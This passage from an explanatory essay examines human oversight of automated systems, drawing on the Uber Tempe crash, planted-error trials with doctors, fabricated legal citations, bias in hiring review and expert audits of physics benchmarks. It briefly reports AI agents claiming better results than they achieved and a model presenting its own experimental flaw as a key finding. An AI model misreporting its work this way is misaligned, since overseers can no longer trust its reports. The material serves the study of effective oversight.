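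A more reliable machine can still be safer overall. In Wolfe's experiment, making the tools ten times rarer reduced the number of missed tools about fivefold rather than tenfold, because people missed a larger share of them. The rarity of a potentially fatal failure is therefore a reason to doubt that the person watching will catch it.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo drove itself on mapped routes, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

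The software could not reliably predict the path of a person crossing away from a crosswalk. It assigned likely goals to the objects it detected, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road mid-block. It could still predict such a path by tracking a person's movement, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

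Uber had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking, the software did nothing for one second. This delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software sounded no warning when the delay began. After that second, the car would brake up to its limit if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Police measured that the car could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.

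Uber chose these limits because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The limits were a known deficiency, and the operator was the compensating control. Volvo's emergency braking could have been another safeguard, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

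That left the operator to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. This allowed the company to run more cars.

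A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and for 34% of that time she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

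| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, treated as stationary | |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle, again treated as stationary | |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
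| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; the one-second pause begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to turn the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

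The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. While she was looking down, the car had travelled about 100 metres.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Drivers coming out of the curve before the crash site would not normally be looking where the woman first appeared, but the road straightened 3.9 seconds before the impact, and she was then in plain view under the street lights. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding.

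Uber relied on a human check, wrongly assuming that operators would keep watching the road trip after trip. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She was trained and could have recognised a pedestrian at once and taken control by braking or steering, but she had stopped watching, so she did not notice the woman in time.

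The operator's distraction can be explained as both misconduct and a lapse of vigilance caused by automation. She placed the phone in the console before setting off, and company policy prohibited using it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Few people would try to watch television while driving an ordinary car through a city, but a self-driving car's apparent competence makes it seem possible. Uber's human oversight also had to work with operators who break rules when they are bored.

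Uber could have discovered the problem by watching the recordings from the inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely did so unless someone had reported an infraction, and the company could not document how often it made spot checks. It still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. In the last quarter of 2017 she had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

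The NTSB listed the company's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised the removal of the second operator, who could have noticed a hazard and reminded the first of her responsibilities. A second person may be more useful for watching the overseer than for repeating the overseer's work. The two-person crews that did no better than single operators had the same aid and the same task, whereas a colleague in the passenger seat can see that the driver is watching a phone.

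When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car. It also added a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and kept the speed to 25 mph. Uber also fixed much of the defect. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block and no longer paused before braking, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman without an operator's help.

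### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The most direct evidence on language models comes from trials in which researchers plant errors in a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers gave half the physicians recommendations without errors and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half. Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

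The group with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group with correct advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult the model.

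The average covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Some of that loss may not be bias. No group worked without the model, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice that would have helped. The trial also does not separate physicians who failed to check from those who checked and found the error convincing. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial cannot show how much it helped, only that a large effect remained afterwards.

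Other experiments have compared AI-assisted work with unaided work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. Jabbour and colleagues had found the same in 2023 with an older kind of AI. In that study, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased model, McKnight's Senior Living reported. Explaining the model's predictions recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

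Before language models arrived, Dratsch and colleagues had found even larger effects among radiologists. In their experiment, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but very experienced readers still got most of these cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small recent simulation with 20 residents and text-based breast-imaging cases, also found a marked protective effect of training level.

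All these experiments expose participants to far more errors than a tool in ordinary use should make. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong. Participants who notice one error may become more careful with the rest, and rare errors are harder to catch, so doctors in practice could do worse. They could also do better, because they can examine and question a real patient.

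Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a ChatGPT-4o tool that gave advice on request at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and judged that 115 contained a potentially harmful recommendation from the model. Clinicians appeared to have followed this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

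So the clinicians stopped at most 42% of the harmful recommendations, and they may have recognised even fewer as harmful. In 62% of all encounters, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool. They therefore ignored harmful advice less often than advice in general, which gives no sign that they were filtering out the harmful advice. The comparison is rough, because some of the harmful advice may have agreed with what the clinician had already decided. In 118 encounters, the tool also helped clinicians reduce or remove a risk in their own first notes.

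Human review has worked well elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. These notes suit human review because errors are common enough to keep people looking, a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and clinicians who dictated a note know what they meant to say. The paper warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to find. It also reports that in simulations with AI-drafted notes, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each one, which would come to 750 hours a month for 10,000 discharge letters.

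### Showing uncertainty and asking for a judgement first

Showing people when a model is likely to be wrong might keep them from trusting it too much in those cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

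The gain is worth having, though the interval includes effects too small to matter. The gain also depends on the three models recognising the error. Researchers can plant a mistake that other models easily detect, but a mistake that all of them tend to make would get a green light, giving the doctor another reason to accept it.

Showing people a model's confidence can lead them to rely on it too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. When the assistant displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not rise. The most useful version showed only the evidence the assistant had found. When the model's judgement was correct, this version raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the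 model was wrong, people did about as well with it as without help (64.0% against 61.5%). For a discharge letter, the equivalent would be to show the doctor the chart entries for each medicine without a reassuring summary.

Designers can also make people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such *cognitive forcing functions* in 2021, including one that asked for a decision before it revealed the AI's suggestion. People followed wrong suggestions less often than they did with ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the interventions that reduce overreliance without improving *appropriate* reliance. People who become more reluctant to accept an AI's answers may also reject some correct ones.

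*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. When people saw the model's two leading answers, their accuracy rose well above the baseline if the model was right, but did not improve meaningfully if it was wrong. When they instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, they showed no such overreliance, but their accuracy stayed close to the baseline whether the model was right or wrong.

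For the discharge letters, a hospital could limit the forced judgement to the part where a mistake is most dangerous. The doctor would list the stopped medicines from the drug chart before the software showed the draft, and the software would then highlight any differences between the doctor's list and the draft's. This uses up some of the time the tool saves, and a doctor in a hurry can fill in the list carelessly, so the hospital would have to measure whether it works.

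Changes that make oversight more convenient should also be tested for their effect on accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display for people who check the work of AI agents. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An organisation that only surveyed its overseers would have concluded that the display made oversight better.

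### Court cases that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, including names, dates and quotations. Lawyers have known this since at least June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. Their filing had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

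Invented cases are among the easiest AI defects for a person to catch. The lawyer only has to look up whether the case exists, not judge whether an argument is sound. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that free tools are enough for this. The lawyer doesn't have to check within seconds, and nobody can file the document until the lawyer decides to. If an invented case still reaches a judge, probably nobody looked it up.

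Invented material still reaches judges. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on it. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the database's total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Many of the people involved had no legal training. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in October and counted 885 by people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, long after the defect became widely known. One judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", as quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

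Some people may not realise that they are supposed to be overseeing an AI. In autumn 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. According to a Guardian story quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer shown in an ordinary internet search. A rule that lawyers must check the output of AI tools does little to help someone who thinks they are using a search engine.

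The database cannot show how often lawyers fail to check. Calculating a rate would require the number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows, and the number of invented citations that lawyers removed before filing, which leave no trace. The database also misses invented citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, or that a court handled without mentioning them in writing. Charlotin thinks that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Given how widely lawyers now use AI, he could well be right, and most may be checking properly. The count shows only that an easy, well-publicised check still fails hundreds of times a year, despite serious penalties for skipping it.

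The trend is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the number fell largely because developers repaired the defect, and the decline is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful. Courts may also have tired of writing about the problem, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

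Software can now look up every citation before a document is filed, which is the part of the check that people neglect. People get bored, and after a thousand real citations they expect the next one to be real, but software checks each one the same way. A lawyer still has to read the decisions, because a model can cite a real case for something the court never held.

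## When the overseer cannot judge the output

An alert overseer who cannot tell a right output from a wrong one may approve both. For example, looking up a citation takes patience but very little skill, while judging whether the cited decision supports the argument takes legal knowledge, and a lawyer may concentrate for an hour and still get it wrong. Remedies for inattention, such as short shifts or practice with known errors, don't supply missing knowledge.

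An overseer needs to be able to catch the particular defect, a skill that can differ greatly from overall ability. A court clerk without a law degree can check whether a cited case exists, even if the model that made it up is far better at answering legal questions. A senior surgeon may be better than the AI at most medical tasks but miss a dose that is too high for a patient with weak kidneys, which a ward pharmacist would spot. A hospital should therefore choose overseers for their ability to catch the defect in question, which seniority predicts poorly.

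### When to overrule a system that is usually right

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. The person who checks it is right 85% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. Over 10,000 questions, their answers would divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| AI wrong | 425 | 75 |

The person and the AI disagree on 1,850 questions, and the person is right on 425 of them, or about 23%. Always using the person's answer lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%, while always using the AI's answer keeps it at 95% but makes the check worthless.

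The person can improve on the AI only if they can tell their right objections from their wrong ones. Suppose they overrule the AI only when they have a further sign that they are right, such as strong certainty or an entry in a patient's record. If the sign is present for a share *t* of their right objections and a share *f* of their wrong ones, they correct 425*t* errors and introduce 1,425*f* new ones. The check helps only if 425*t* is greater than 1,425*f*, so the sign must be more than 1,425 / 425, or about 3.4, times as common among right objections as among wrong ones.

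| When the person overrules the AI | *t* | *f* | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 425 | 1,425 | 85.0% |
| When fairly confident | 60% | 20% | 255 | 285 | 94.7% |
| When confident, with better judgement | 80% | 20% | 340 | 285 | 95.6% |
| When a record proves the objection | 90% | 1% | 383 | 14 | 98.7% |

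The person in the third row is three times as likely to feel confident when right as when wrong. That is decent self-knowledge, but the results are still slightly worse. The last row describes the clerk who looks up a case, or a doctor who finds atenolol in the admission note but not in the draft. Neither has to be cleverer than the model, because the evidence shows whether the output is right.

The required ratio rises as the model improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the sign would have to be about 17.5 times as common among right objections as among wrong ones. The person in the fourth row, who raised accuracy from 95% to 95.6%, would then lower it from 99% to 96.7%. If a hospital lets doctors overrule its model on judgement alone, overrides that used to raise accuracy may therefore lower it after an update improves the model.

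Overruling the AI is also riskier when the person and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong. If some questions were hard for both, so that both were wrong on 275 questions instead of 75, the person would be right in only about 16% of the disagreements.

An organisation can send disagreements between the person and the AI to a third reviewer instead of letting the person settle them. The 1,850 disputed questions contain 425 of the AI's 500 errors, so the reviewer could find most of the errors by examining less than a fifth of the questions. If the reviewer were right 95% of the time, independently of the other two, overall accuracy would be about 98.3%. A second copy of the same model would not be a suitable third reviewer.

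Accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose the AI calls a case safe, the person calls it dangerous, and missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The person should stop the case if their chance of being right is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. With equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases, that chance is 23%, so the person should stop it. But if only 2% of cases are dangerous, and the AI and the person are each as accurate as before on both safe and dangerous cases, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Stopping the case would make sense only if a missed danger were more than 164 times as bad as a false alarm.

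### What experiments on people working with AI found

Results from real people broadly fit this arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

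| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An organisation that compares only assisted and unassisted staff will see the improvement but may never discover that the AI would have done better alone.

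Two tasks from a single study illustrate the split. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Participants in both tasks came from the same pool and used the same interface. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. By the calculation above, the people classifying birds started with better odds of being right when they disagreed with the AI, and they probably also had better signs of which answer to trust.

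In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the signing doctor does. The type of task made a significant difference, but on average neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence did. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to gain when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19, not significantly different from zero).

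The results behind the average vary widely between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now old. A newer model will more often be the stronger partner, which these results suggest makes a loss more likely. But average accuracy can also understate the value of a compensating control. A hospital may want a doctor's review that prevents a few lethal errors, even if it introduces enough harmless ones to raise the total.

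Walter (2023) cited similar evidence, including a laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. He therefore proposed using people to monitor AI only where someone has proved that their monitoring prevents harm in that particular case.

Later work on medical diagnosis is more favourable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people and several AI models were the most accurate, and adding even one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, noticeably improved the result. The article attributes this to people and models making systematically different errors, which cancel out.

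This is compatible with the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Pooling separate diagnoses spares each member of a group from deciding whom to believe, but a doctor who can edit a finished draft has to make that decision and has no independent answer to pool. Having the doctor list the stopped medicines before reading the draft, as suggested earlier, comes closer to pooling, but the hospital would still need a rule for settling differences between the list and the draft.

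### When the overseer shares the defect

The calculation assumed that the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's. This assumption is often wrong for discrimination, because a model can learn from past decisions the same preferences its overseers hold.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested such overseers in 2023. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

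Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each compared 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from every pair. About a third worked without AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

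The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one, and they tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

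Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias. The professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by following it every time. Their overrides did not remove the discrimination, because they followed the generic model more when it matched their own preferences and overrode the fair one in favour of applicants they preferred.

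People were much more willing to go along with an AI in an experiment at the University of Washington. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without an AI and then with simulated suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. Human review did not reliably filter out the AI's bias in either experiment.

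Discrimination may not be visible in any single case. An overseer who sees the model choose a man over a woman whose interview score was slightly lower cannot tell whether it would have chosen the woman if the scores had been reversed. The pattern appears only when someone compares the outcomes of many decisions, so even a perfectly fair overseer who reviews cases one at a time may be unable to catch it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias and setting clear guidelines on when to override the AI.

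The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted more guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, a person has little chance to learn which of their objections are right.

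### Expert reviewers and current models

In some fields, models are now good enough that when experts disagree with them, the experts are often wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write scripts but no human hints, got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

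Chandra and colleagues initially counted several more of the model's answers as errors because they differed from the specialists' solutions. When they consulted the specialists, they learned that those solutions contained subtle mistakes, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. An overseer who had overruled the model based on the original solutions would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The disagreement was still useful because it prompted the specialists to check their own work. Nobody had the same reason to recheck the problems on which the model and the specialists agreed, so an error they shared could have gone unnoticed.

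A larger audit supports the same conclusion. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty and graduate researchers to find out why models had failed questions in six physics benchmarks. In three benchmarks based on public exercises and examinations, the reviewers examined 152 cases in which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed only four to the model and the other 148 to a defective question, a defective official solution, or a grading program that had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official solution had √6P/18, which is the same number.

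On these benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had reviewers check only the questions that the model had apparently failed. The audit could therefore correct answers wrongly marked as failures, but it cannot measure how often graders accepted a wrong answer, which is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer.

A careful reader could catch some of the errors in the physics calculations. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would have noticed. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer and subtler errors. In one, it took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. A reader could catch that by comparing the data with the question, without being able to do the calculation.

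Reviewers are much better placed to judge work when they know what it is for. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) report that the best models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability, met the employee standard.

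GPT-6 Astra, the model that had done so well in physics, failed in a pilot experiment it ran on other models. It set the response length limit too low for them, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who knows how such experiments work can recognise this flaw in the set-up without being better than the model at physics or programming.

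The physics questions each had one right answer and a complete problem statement, while Epoch's tasks depended on context and taste. Hong and colleagues found the models stronger on clearly defined tasks and weaker on open-ended ones. Epoch's staff wrote the standard and did the grading, so their grades show that they could still find shortfalls, but not how many they missed. The tasks on which models fall short also change over time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because one model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

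### Checking can be easier than producing

An overseer can sometimes verify a result that they could not have produced. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't understand a model's change to a program can still time the program to see whether it runs faster.

Measurement of this kind is particularly useful when a model overstates what it has done. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an evaluation in which AI agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". A reviewer with the measured results does not have to rely on the agents' own account.

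Checking an output is easy only if the overseer has something to check it against. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems with solutions that were "simple to verify but difficult to guess", and these were simple to verify because a specialist had already worked out the answers. A physicist who uses the same model on a new problem has no such answer, and may have to repeat much of the calculation to check the model's output.

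Checking what is in the output also tends to be easier than checking that nothing is missing. A doctor can verify a listed medicine by finding it on the drug chart, but has to search all the notes to be sure that no stopped medicine is missing from the list. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by triggering it, but no single run will show that a program has no bugs. To check for omissions, the overseer still has to decide what a complete answer would contain.

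### Machine-checked proofs

For mathematics and some software, a computer can do all the checking. A person or an AI writes both the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The overseer does not have to follow the argument, which may be thousands of lines long, or trust whoever wrote it.

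This has let people accept AI results that few could check by hand. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, among the open problems that AI agents have solved. When OpenAI announced the result in September 2026, it also released a formal proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.

A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must still check that the statement is the intended one, including every definition it relies on. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts lists and states the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the computer would accept a valid proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

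Formal languages have conventions that make such mistakes easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula may therefore look like the one in a textbook but mean something different in certain cases. The reviewer also has to confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, using the list of assumptions that Lean can produce on request.

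Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. But the reader needs to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong definition, and some definitions depend on long chains of others.

Few outputs outside mathematics and software have a precise standard of correctness. A hospital could have software verify that every medicine in a letter appears on the drug chart, but a letter that mentions no medicines would pass. If the hospital also requires the letter to account for every medicine on the chart, the software will catch a letter that omits atenolol, provided the chart is right. The software still cannot prove whether stopping atenolol was a good decision for the patient.

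### Splitting the task

An organisation can also divide the work so that people judge only the parts they are good at, instead of approving the AI's complete answer. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred experiments and found only three that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In these three, the combination did better on average than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the evidence is compatible with a substantial gain or a substantial loss.

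For the discharge letters, the model could write the account of the hospital stay while a pharmacist prepared the medication list from the records. The pharmacist would then do the part where the model's defect is dangerous, and nobody would have to spot a missing line in a fluent draft. This is closer to a repair than to a compensating control, since the model no longer does the task it does badly. Someone still has to check that the two parts agree, because the model might write that the patient should continue the usual tablets when the pharmacist has listed one of them as stopped.

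Another way to split a task is to have the AI produce the whole output and people check it step by step. A reviewer who could not judge a forty-page analysis may be able to judge each of its steps. The danger is that an early error can carry through later steps that are otherwise correct. In the physics evaluation, GLM 5.3 made a sign error near the start of a linked set of problems, and the error spread through the rest. A reviewer given one of the later steps and the result it started from could have found every line correct.

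Epoch's pilot experiment has the same structure. A person assigned to check the statistics would have correctly confirmed that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The mistake was in the set-up, and it affected the result only through the interpretation. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the assumptions that connect the parts, and that person needs the overview that dividing the work was meant to make unnecessary.

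### AI assistance for the reviewer

The reviewer can also have an AI look for errors. This helps most when the AI turns a judgement into something the reviewer can look up. Suppose a second model checks a draft letter against the ward notes and flags atenolol as listed in the admission note but missing from the letter. The doctor can then confirm the omission by opening the note, rather than having to spot it unaided. An objection backed by this kind of evidence is much more likely to be right.

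The possible gain is large for errors that people rarely find on their own. In the earlier example, the doctors caught 10% of 40 plausible errors a month and let 36 through. If an assistant flagged 80% of them, and the doctors confirmed 95% of the flagged errors and still caught 10% of the others, about 9 would get through. If the assistant shared the drafting model's weaknesses and flagged only 20%, about 29 would get through. The benefit depends almost entirely on how many of the drafting model's errors the assistant flags, so the hospital should measure this on real errors before it counts on any improvement.

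An AI assistant that helps the overseer is likely to share the weaknesses of the system being overseen if both are built on the same model. Models can also misjudge their own work, as GPT-6 Astra did when it presented a flaw in its pilot experiment as a finding.

Chandra and colleagues considered using a language model to compare the agents' formulas with the specialists', but decided against it because the model would have added another source of error. Instead, they rewrote the questions to require numerical answers, which are easier to compare. Where an organisation can remove a judgement from the process in this way, doing so will usually be safer than adding another model.

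An AI judge can still grade better than a rigid program. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, the main problem on two benchmarks that graded by fixed rules was that they rejected correct answers. A third benchmark also used a language model as a judge, and there the reviewers found only three such rejections in 22 cases, while 18 cases came from defective questions or solutions. The AI judge could recognise that two formulas were equal, but it could not correct for a wrong solution in the benchmark.

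The overseer remains responsible for everything the assistant does not flag, and may read those parts less carefully because they were not flagged. A seeded test should therefore include errors that the assistant is known to miss. False alarms are harmless only if the overseer can recognise them. For example, an assistant might flag a dose because it "seems high for this patient" without citing a test result or a guideline. A doctor who could not judge the dose cannot judge that objection either, and has to guess which of the two models is right unless someone better placed, such as a specialist pharmacist, examines the case.

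## When the overseer lacks the time or power to act

An overseer who notices an error and recognises it can still be too late, or may have no way to stop it. Whether there is enough time depends on this comparison:

time before harm > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + system's response time

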